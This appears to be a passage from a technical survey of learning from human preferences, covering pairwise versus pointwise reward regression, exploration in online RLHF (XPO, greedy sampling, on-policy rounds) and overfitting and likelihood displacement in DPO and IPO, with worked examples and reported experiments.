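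With linear rewards, differencing loses information. Suppose there is one feature with an unknown weight. The common response has feature value 1, and a rare response, with probability 0.01, has feature value 2. The common response's reward and the reward gap between the two responses both equal the weight, so pointwise regression can estimate the gap from any rating. Pairwise regression can use only pairs that contain one response of each kind, about 20 in 1,000, and its standard error is 14 times as large. Pointwise regression is more precise here because the ratings have a meaningful zero, which people's comparisons cannot provide.

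The general bounds for d features lead to much the same conclusion. The main noise term is s²d/N for pointwise regression and s²d_C/N for pairwise regression, where d_C counts only directions that vary within a prompt. The bounds also have terms of order 1/N², which depend on how extreme the rarest feature vectors (pointwise) or feature differences (pairwise) are. Either method can be worse by any factor, so neither is always better.

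Lee and colleagues simulated the trade-off with 200 prompts and eight sampled responses to each. Responses fell into two groups, and only the group affected the reward. For each prompt, most samples came from one group. The table shows the regret of pointwise regression minus the regret of pairwise regression, so positive numbers favor pairwise regression.

| Share of samples from the other group | No prompt effect | Prompt effect of 0.5 | Prompt effect of 2 |
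|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.2 | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

In this design, differencing fails completely if no samples come from the other group, but once even 2% do, it does almost no harm and can help a great deal.

A second experiment used 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models rated the responses, and linear scorers using the Llama model's frozen features picked the best response to each of 200 unseen prompts. With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, pairwise regression had lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 10%, 13% and 24%. The advantage was inconsistent with fewer ratings, and InstructGPT's labelers ranked only four to nine responses per prompt, far fewer than 64. In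 a test on 100 competition mathematics problems, the scores were 16 correct answers against 15 with one type of scorer and 13 against 10 with another, differences that could easily be due to chance.

### When "no harder" is true

Learning from comparisons takes essentially no more episodes of interaction with the environment than learning from numeric rewards, provided the algorithm tolerates enough error in its rewards. The number of human judgments needed may differ, but it grows at the same rate, 1/ε², in both cases. For bandits, Ben Yahmed and colleagues go further and say that preference feedback is as statistically efficient as direct rewards, because κ appears only in a lower-order term of their regret bound.

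The constant factor between comparisons and numeric ratings depends on how noisy the ratings are. If each rating has noise with standard deviation s, the difference between two ratings has variance 2s², while a comparison at a reward gap of z measures that gap with variance 2 + e^z + e^(−z). Near a tie, one comparison is as informative as a pair of ratings with a noise standard deviation of 1.4 reward units each. That equivalent noise level rises to 1.9 at InstructGPT's typical gap of about 1.6, and to 8.7 at a gap of 5. Careful raters with a steady scale would beat comparisons at any of these gaps, but raters who drift by two units from one response to the next would do worse than comparisons at the typical gap. Which kind of rater a developer has is an empirical question that can't be answered by theorems about learning algorithms.

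The exception is decisions that depend on an absolute level of reward. For example, a system can use ratings to decide whether its answer is good enough to give or whether to pass the question to a person. It can use comparisons for this only if passing the question on is one of the options people compare.

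## Collecting new comparisons during training

An offline learner can only guard against gaps in its data, but a learner that can request labels during training can fill those gaps by generating new responses and having people, or a model standing in for people, compare them. The number of labels it needs depends on which responses it generates.

### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

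The simplest online method, used by online DPO, repeatedly draws two responses from the current policy, gets a label and refits as in offline training. Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, β is 0.05, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability e^(−10), or about once in 22,000 samples. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(1/β) = e^20, so it almost always gives that response. But until the better response turns up, every pair contains the worse response twice, and the labels carry no information. A learner that keeps sampling from the reference policy waits about 11,000 rounds for the better response to appear.

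Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can happen for any β below about 0.087. In their two-response problem, online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the penalized optimum for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

### Optimism and XPO

The usual remedy is optimism, the mirror image of pessimism. The learner ranks policies by the highest value consistent with the data. Let J̃(π) be that highest value, with all values measured relative to a fixed baseline, and let πₜ be the policy that maximizes it in round t. If the confidence set contains the true reward, J(π*) ≤ J̃(π*) ≤ J̃(πₜ), and therefore

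J(π*) − J(πₜ) ≤ J̃(πₜ) − J(πₜ).

The right side is the error of the optimistic reward on the learner's own policy. If this error is small, πₜ is nearly optimal, and if it is large, comparing responses from πₜ and the baseline tends to reveal the error. Optimism requires accurate rewards only for the policy that the learner is about to sample, whereas pessimism requires them for a good policy that the data may not cover.

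Maximizing over a confidence set is as hard for a neural network as minimizing over one. XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, avoids the search by training the policy directly. It relies on the identity behind DPO. If π_r maximizes the penalized objective for a reward r, then

β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V_r(x),

where V_r(x) is the highest penalized value available on prompt x. The left side therefore serves as a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Each round of XPO has three steps:

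1. Draw a prompt x, a response y from the current policy and a response ỹ from the reference policy.
2. Have someone compare y with ỹ, and add the result to the data.
3. Choose as the next policy the one in the class Π that minimizes

α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) − Σᵢ log σ( β log( π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) ) − β log( π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ) ) ).

The second sum is the DPO loss. The first is the exploration bonus, which has weight α and lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. By the identity, the average of β log π_r(ỹ | x) over reference responses is a constant plus the average of r(x, ỹ) − V_r(x). Lowering this average favors reward functions under which the best policy gains a lot over the reference policy. In the example with two responses, the bonus moves probability from the common response to the rare one, so the learner tries the rare one almost immediately.

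The guarantee depends on a coverability coefficient,

C_cov = min over μ of the largest π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where the largest value runs over all policies in Π and all prompts and responses. Earlier coverage coefficients fixed μ as the distribution of the data. Here μ is the best distribution that anyone could have sampled from, and the learner does not need to know it. In the example, the density ratio to the reference policy can reach 22,000, but C_cov is at most 2, because μ can give each response half the time. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each one. If the class contains a million policies that each favor a different response, C_cov is about a million, and the learner may have to try them all.

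Write J_β for expected reward minus the KL penalty, and π*_β for its maximizer, which the theorem assumes is in Π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy from T rounds satisfies

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ c · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · log T · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) / T ),

where c is a constant and V_max is the largest absolute value of β log(π/π_ref) in the class.

This bound measures success on the penalized objective. For any comparison policy π,

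J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

because removing the penalty can only raise the value of π̂, and it raises the value of π by exactly the last term. XPO's bound has no factor of e^(1/β), so β can shrink as T grows, and the guarantee then holds for the true reward as well. The cost is computational. The loss is not convex in general, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β shrinks.

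They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a preference model as the judge. It scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2 against 24.9. They warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains could be noise.

### What to compare a new response with

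XPO compares each new response with one from the reference policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this choice can itself cause exponential delays. In its example, three responses have rewards 0, R_max and R_max − 2, and the reference policy almost always gives the first. As in the earlier example with rewards 10, 9 and 0, the learner cannot tell which of the two good responses is better by comparing them with such a weak one. If the reference policy gives each good response with probability 1/k, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner stays 0.01 or more below the penalized optimum for min(k, e^(R_max)/2) rounds. The exponential factor in XPO's bound is therefore partly due to how it chooses pairs. SE-POPO avoids this factor by replacing the comparison policy in stages.

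Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, even with a bonus. Suppose three responses have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the learner measures its optimism relative to a fixed policy that mostly gives the first. If the learner has not yet sampled the first response, the second and third both look promising because their gaps to the first are unknown. It then keeps comparing the second with the third, which gives no information about either gap. Li and Yan proved that VPO, an existing algorithm of this kind, has a loss of at least 1/2 for ½e^(R_max/β) rounds with probability at least 16%.

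Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures its optimism relative to the current policy. The standard of comparison therefore improves with the policy. With A possible responses and no KL penalty, the regret is of order (A^1.5 · R_max^1.5 + A² · R_max)√T, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the reward scale R_max, but the theorem does not account for information shared between responses or prompts, so we can infer little from it about language models.

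Randomness can replace the bonus, as in the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) randomizes the value function, pairs trajectories from newer and older policies, and proves regret of order √T on the true reward.

### Faster rates under the KL penalty

The KL penalty changes which policy is best, and it also changes how much a small mistake costs. Consider one prompt with two responses, A and B, that the reference policy gives equally often. Let Δ be the true reward gap and p the probability of A. Up to a constant, the penalized objective is

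pΔ − β[ p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ].

Its second derivative is −β/(p(1 − p)), which is −4β or lower everywhere. The objective is therefore a curved hill with its top at p* = σ(Δ/β). A learner that trusts its estimate Δ̂ chooses p̂ = σ(Δ̂/β) instead. Close to the top of a hill, the drop in height grows with the square of the distance from the top. The exact loss is β times the KL divergence of p̂ from p*, and

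loss ≤ (Δ̂ − Δ)² / (8β).

After n comparisons of two nearly equal responses, the mean squared error of Δ̂ is about 4/n, so the expected loss is at most about 1/(2βn).

Without the penalty, the objective is linear in p, so the learner picks whichever response looks better and loses the full gap when it is wrong. The expected loss peaks at 0.34/√n, when the gap is about 1.5/√n and too small to detect reliably. The penalized bound falls below that peak once n exceeds about 2.2/β², which is 220 comparisons at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.01. With fewer comparisons, the penalty gives no faster rate.

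Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, extended the argument to any number of responses. The loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error, averaged over a policy that is optimal for some reward between the estimate and the truth. They also proved that, for a class with covering number N, every algorithm needs at least order

min( log N / (βε), log N / ε² )

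comparisons on some problem to come within ε of the penalized optimum. The faster rate is therefore possible only when ε is smaller than β.

Their algorithm comes close to this limit in two stages. It first compares pairs from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the best penalized policy for it. It then compares pairs from that policy and refits on all the data. For rewards of at most B, the total is of order

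( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ) · e^B · log(N/δ),

where D² is the largest squared reward error on any response relative to the average squared error under the reference policy. The first stage has to bring the reward error below β on every response. After that, the probabilities under the intermediate policy are within a constant factor of the optimal ones, and the second stage no longer depends on the coverage of the reference policy. Coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. But with D² = 100 and β = 0.1, the 1/(βε) term dominates only when ε is below 0.001. For larger ε, the first stage takes most of the labels.

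The faster rate does not hold for the true reward. To come within ε of a comparison policy π on the true reward, the conversion above requires β to be at most about ε/KL(π ‖ π_ref). At this value, 1/(βε) again grows as 1/ε². The result is most useful to a developer who wants to stay close to the reference policy anyway, for instance because the reward model is unreliable far from it.

### Greedy sampling

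The penalty also makes exploration easier. In each round, the algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* fits a reward by maximum likelihood and computes the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for that reward, without an exploration bonus. It then collects a comparison between a response from this policy and one from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss on the penalized objective in round t is of order 1/t, so the total regret over T rounds grows only as log T.

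A greedy learner normally fails when a few unlucky labels make it permanently stop sampling a good response. Here the bounded likelihood ratio that makes pessimism unnecessary offline also prevents this failure, unless β is very small. Each response keeps at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so the learner can still sample it and later labels can correct the early ones. This factor is 37% at β = 1 but about 10^(−44) at β = 0.01, which is too small to prevent the failure in practice.

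The original regret bound also contains the eluder dimension, which can be very large even for a small network. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed it with a short argument. Any two candidate policies differ in their probability for a response by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The squared reward error that determines the loss in round t is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the squared error under any earlier policy. The likelihood argument limits the total of those earlier errors to a multiple of log(|R|T/δ), so their average falls as 1/t. Summing over the rounds gives a regret of order

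(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(|R|T/δ).

The eluder dimension is unnecessary when the penalty is strong, because every earlier policy has already sampled the responses that the next one will give. The same paper traces the constants in the original proof and finds that they also give a factor of (1/β)e^(2/β), rather than the e^(1/β) in the published theorem.

The table compares this bound with the paper's bound for an optimistic algorithm when the eluder dimension d is 1,000 and there are 100,000 rounds. It omits constants and the factor that depends on |R|.

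| Regret bound | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: (1/β) e^(2/β) log T | 85 | 1,300 | 1.3 million | 56 billion |
| Optimistic: the smaller of d/β and √(dT) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The greedy bound is better at β = 1 and β = 0.5, but at β = 0.2 it exceeds the largest possible loss over 100,000 rounds. Li and Yan cite values of β of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, far into the range where the greedy bound is uninformative. In the example with a response of reference probability e^(−10), a greedy learner also has to wait for the reference policy to produce that response, so the exponential is not just a product of the proof.

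Simulations are consistent with this. With six responses and β = 1, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* found that greedy and optimistic learners converged at similar speeds, though the greedy learner had slightly higher regret. Wang, Hong and Wang varied β from 2 to 0.0005 in a small problem with numeric rewards, over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic algorithm did better once the penalty was weak enough.

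### Rounds that improve each other's coverage

Developers who train in rounds usually collect a large batch each time and add no bonus. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this can work much better than labeling one large batch at the start. In each round, their version of on-policy DPO draws all pairs from the current policy and fits the next policy to that batch alone. The policies have the form

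π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(θ·φ(x, y)),

and the target θ* is the penalized optimum for the true reward. Let C(r) measure how poorly a policy at distance r from the target can cover it. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r). If the current policy is within rₖ of the target, a batch of n comparisons brings the next one within

rₖ₊₁ = √( a · C(rₖ) / n ),

where a collects the other factors. A smaller error means better coverage, which makes the error after the next batch smaller still.

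Suppose the starting distance is 5, C(r) is e^(2r), and the batch is just large enough for the first round to reduce the distance to 1. The table shows how the bound changes with each round and compares it with the bound the same formula gives for an offline learner that takes all its pairs from the starting policy.

| Batches used | Distance, new pairs each round | Distance, all pairs from the start |
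|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.0068 | 0.50 |

The error bound stops falling after the third round because each fit uses only the newest batch, and coverage can't improve much more. Lowering the bound further requires a larger batch. If the first batch is too small, the bound never falls below the starting distance, and more rounds of the same size do not help. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), where R is the largest starting distance, the bound shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order R/√n.

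For β close to 1/R, so that rewards stay within a fixed range, the totals needed to reach a distance of ε from the target are of order

offline: C(R) / ε²

on-policy: R²/ε² + C(R) · log(R/ε),

up to further logarithms. The offline total is a lower bound for every method that takes its pairs only from the starting policy. With C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 56,000 on-policy. Kim and colleagues call the difference exponential, but this describes only how C(R) enters. Both totals still grow as 1/ε². C(R) can itself be exponential in R, and therefore in 1/β, so on-policy training still pays the price that Xie and colleagues identified, but pays it about once per round instead of 1/ε² times. The proved threshold also contains a factor of more than 2,800d² for d features, so it cannot guide the choice of an actual batch size.

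The formula for rₖ₊₁ suggests how to divide a labeling budget among batches. The first batch must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large because the target precision is high, but the batches in between can be small. If C(r) grows fast enough, the first and last batches contain nearly all the labels.

Kim and colleagues can also remove the dependence on C(R) by drawing half the pairs from a distribution designed in advance to cover all feature directions. Two rounds of order dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough. Computing this distribution requires optimizing over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for free text.

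In the language-model experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round, while some existing methods could get worse with more rounds. The theory assumes that the labels follow the true preferences exactly. When a model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences instead, including its mistakes.

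## Overfitting in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), replaces both the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single logistic regression on the policy. It usually trains on a fixed dataset of comparisons. When a pair of responses has only a few comparisons and they all favor the same response, nothing in the loss prevents the policy from fitting a preference probability arbitrarily close to 1.

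### From the KL penalty to a loss on the policy

For a prompt x and a reward r, define the policy

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the identity that XPO uses:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the penalized objective shows that, for every policy π,

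E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and its KL divergence is smallest when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. But β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ therefore depends only on the optimal policy and the reference policy. Replacing the optimal policy with a trainable policy π gives the DPO loss, to which XPO adds its exploration bonus:

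L(π) = − Σᵢ log σ(mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the value of β log(π/π_ref) for the winner of comparison i minus its value for the loser.

This is the usual likelihood of the choices, with mᵢ as the fitted reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality if the policy class is unrestricted.

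In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the preferred response the higher probability. The derivation of their equivalence doesn't require this condition. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses a probability of 1%, the reward gap is 1 and β is 1. The optimal policy under the KL penalty then gives it 2.7%, and so does the policy that minimizes the expected DPO loss. Yang and colleagues are right that the loss can fall while the policy still favors the worse response, but in this example the optimal policy under the KL penalty also favors that response.

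Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum as long as the logistic loss has a minimum, even when choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The loss often has no minimum when each pair has few labels.

### Three wins out of three

Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and the better one wins 80% of comparisons. The true reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, and at β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.8. If people compare the pair three times, the better response wins all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. When that happens, every increase in the fitted gap makes the labels more probable, so the loss keeps falling as the gap goes to infinity and the policy's probability for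 the better response approaches 1.

Raising β does not help. At β = 10, the optimal policy is close to the reference policy and gives the better response a probability of only 0.53. DPO still drives this probability to 1, because an infinite reward gap divided by any β is infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

More comparisons of the same pair would make unanimous labels less likely (11% after ten), but preference datasets often have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. A network shares weights across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can keep a gap small. But once the network can fit every label, the loss has no minimum, as in logistic regression with more features than comparisons. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) excludes this case from its guarantee by assuming finite log-ratios and a loss that attains its minimum.

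### ΨPO and identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how the objective values a win. They define a general objective, ΨPO, which a policy π should maximize:

E[ Ψ(P(y beats y′)) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from π, y′ comes from the policy μ that generated the compared responses, Ψ is any nondecreasing function, and τ has the role of β. With Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the Bradley–Terry model turns the first term into expected reward plus a constant, which gives the objective of RLHF and DPO. Raising the win rate q from 99% to 99.6% increases this Ψ about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and Ψ goes to infinity as q approaches 100%.

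Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximizes its win rate against μ, minus the penalty. Let w(y) be the win rate of response y against μ. By the same argument as for DPO, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/τ). Since w lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ).

To learn this policy from labels, write h(y, y′) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)). At the optimum, h(y, y′) equals (w(y) − w(y′))/τ. Nobody observes w, but Azar and colleagues proved that a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates. If both responses are independent draws from μ, this changes the expected squared error only by a constant. Counting each comparison in both orders then gives the IPO loss:

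L(π) = Σᵢ ( h(yᵢ⁺, yᵢ⁻) − 1/(2τ) )².

Each label now pulls the gap towards the finite value 1/(2τ). If a response wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the best-fitting gap is (p − 1/2)/τ. With τ = 1 and three wins out of three, the gap is 0.5 and the winner's probability is 0.62.

That figure is not directly comparable with DPO's, because even with unlimited data, IPO at τ = 1 would give the better response a probability of only 0.57. The last column of the table uses τ = 0.216, where IPO's limit is 0.8, the same as the correct answer for DPO.

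| Wins out of three | Chance of this result | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited data | – | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Even on equal terms, IPO avoids the extremes, but with so few labels its estimate is still rough.

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on small problems without prompts, running 18,000 training steps with ten random seeds. In one dataset, response A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO gave A a probability close to 1 at every τ, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large. At τ = 1, the exact IPO solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. In another test, they report that DPO reduced the probability of a response that had never won to 0, while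 IPO lowered it gradually as τ fell. The dataset printed for this test cannot produce that result, because it contains only one win each for A and B and does not include C.

Another test used four responses whose win rates include a cycle. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO picked the response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO picked one that beats just one of the others 99% of the time. But if people compare all pairs equally often, the exact DPO solution ranks responses by average win rate and picks the same response as IPO, so the reported difference does not follow from the DPO loss itself. The results for unanimous records are stronger evidence because they do follow from the loss.

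### What IPO gives up

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of how the compared responses were sampled. In the earlier example with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, suppose μ almost always gives the worst response. The two good responses then have nearly equal win rates, and IPO hardly distinguishes between them, however much data it has. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO with unlimited data would recover the difference of 1 between their rewards.

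A fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO trains the policy toward the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/(2τ). If the reference policy gives the losing response 20 times the probability of the winning one, IPO can reverse the order only when 1/(2τ) exceeds log 20, which requires τ below 0.17.

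In language-model experiments, IPO has no consistent advantage. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs for grade-school math problems:

| Model size (parameters) | DPO accuracy | IPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 81.4% |

Li also ran 20 versions of the loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for multiple tests. The test could miss moderate differences, since even the best version's 4.1-point lead was not significant. The runs also made only three passes over the data at a low learning rate, so they may have ended before the gaps grew large. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain from IPO on two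 review-writing tasks.

### Reward models, early stopping and label smoothing

An explicit reward model has the same problem. When one response wins all three comparisons, the model's likelihood has no maximum, and the KL penalty would have no effect on a policy that maximized the infinite reward. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model and so underfit it. If training stops at a reward gap of 2, the penalized policy gives the winner a probability of 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 10, so β again affects the policy.

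A DPO run that stops at a fitted gap of 2 produces exactly the same probabilities, so the protection comes from stopping early, not from having a separate reward model. A separate model does let practitioners stop reward training before choosing β.

Early stopping works because the gap grows slowly. In the example with two responses and three wins, small gradient steps on the two log-probabilities make the fitted gap m follow

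m + e^m − 1 = 2β²t,

where t is training time. If the policy needs 100 steps to reach the correct probability of 0.8 at β = 1, it needs about 2,300 to reach 0.99 and 23,000 to reach 0.999. But the right moment to stop depends on the pair. A response with a true win rate of 60% that happened to win all its comparisons should stop after 21 steps, and one with a true win rate of 95% after about 480. A single stopping time for the whole dataset has to compromise between them.

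Label smoothing instead gives the loss a finite minimum. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability ε:

− (1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

For a unanimous pair, the minimum is at σ(m) = 1 − ε, so ε = 0.2 gives the correct value of 0.8 in the example. On such pairs, IPO is equivalent to label smoothing with ε = 0.38 and β = τ. Smoothing introduces error when the data already reflect how often people disagree. With unlimited labels on the same pair, smoothing at ε = 0.2 gives 0.68 instead of 0.8, because it adds noise to choices that are already noisy. Smoothing therefore works better for a network that memorizes single labels than for one that averages over many similar comparisons.

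Experiments suggest that whether DPO needs early stopping depends on how success is measured. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with DPO at β = 0.01. The trained model's summaries beat the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Stopping after one pass would have avoided the decline, but even then the gain was small. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on held-out labels rose from 40% to 50% over three passes and was still about 50% after five. A policy may keep predicting choices equally well while the text it writes gets worse, but the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

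### Guarantees after finitely many steps

If training stops early, a guarantee about the minimum of the loss provides little information about the resulting policy. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) instead tracks the fitted gaps during training. Its main theorem assumes that each response is a single token and that only the last layer is trained. The prompts fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as a personality trait. Prompts that fit the trait have one preferred answer, and prompts that contradict it have the opposite one.

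The gap on a prompt grows faster when other prompts with similar embeddings have the same preferred answer. Im and Li use this to show that, at a certain time, every training gap lies between 0.03 and 1.1. All the training pairs have moved in the right direction and none has run off to infinity. With high probability, the share of new prompts on which the gap has the wrong sign is then at most

2KQ² · e^(−Q^(1/4)/6),

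where Q is the number of training examples per cluster.

This simplified bound falls below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. The theorem also requires the component that all embeddings share to be small enough that the cosine similarity between different concepts is at most 0.2, but Im and Li report high similarity in Llama-2-7B. In their experiments with full fine-tuning, gaps grew more slowly when the model had to learn more concepts at once, which agrees qualitatively with the theory. The theorem's measure of success is also limited, because a positive gap means only that the policy favors the winner over the loser more than the reference policy did.

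*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) extends the analysis to randomly flipped labels, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt are well separated, the error stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. Otherwise, the number of examples needed for flip rate ε grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which means four times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell less on the behavior with the more widely separated embeddings.

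Im and Li recommend measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware loss if it is poor. Their result helps identify when a short run of standard training is enough, but they leave the analysis of noise-aware losses to future work. So there is still no theorem on when label smoothing would be enough.

### When the preferred response loses probability too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, and the gap can grow while both fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but the probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

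This can happen because a language model scores each token by the dot product of its vector with a hidden state. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The components the two vectors share cancel, and the remaining direction may point towards "Yes". Suppose the three vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, and only the hidden state changes. After it shifts by 2 units, the probabilities are as follows.

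| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | 24% |
| Never (dispreferred) | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes (not compared) | 5% | 76% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". When Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", one prompt at a time, the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" gained the most probability.

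For longer responses, their theory predicts more displacement when the summed hidden states of the two responses are similar. They turned this similarity into a score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from a public dataset. The higher the subset's score, the more probability the preferred responses lost.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. It also raised the refusal rate more than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline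 in the preferred responses' probability.

Razin and colleagues found that displacement also occurs with IPO, because both probabilities can still fall when the gap between them is finite. Early stopping limits the damage but does not prevent it. In the summarization experiment of Pipano and colleagues, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

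Pipano and colleagues also show why the KL penalty in the derivation of DPO offers so little protection. Summing the penalty over only the compared responses leads to the same DPO loss. Each response adds a term π log(π/π_ref) to that sum, and this term is lowest when π is about 37% of π_ref. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy under this partial penalty cuts every compared response to about 37% of its original probability or less. This policy has the same DPO loss as the one that the full penalty would select.

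## Coverage requirements of direct preference optimization and proposed corrections

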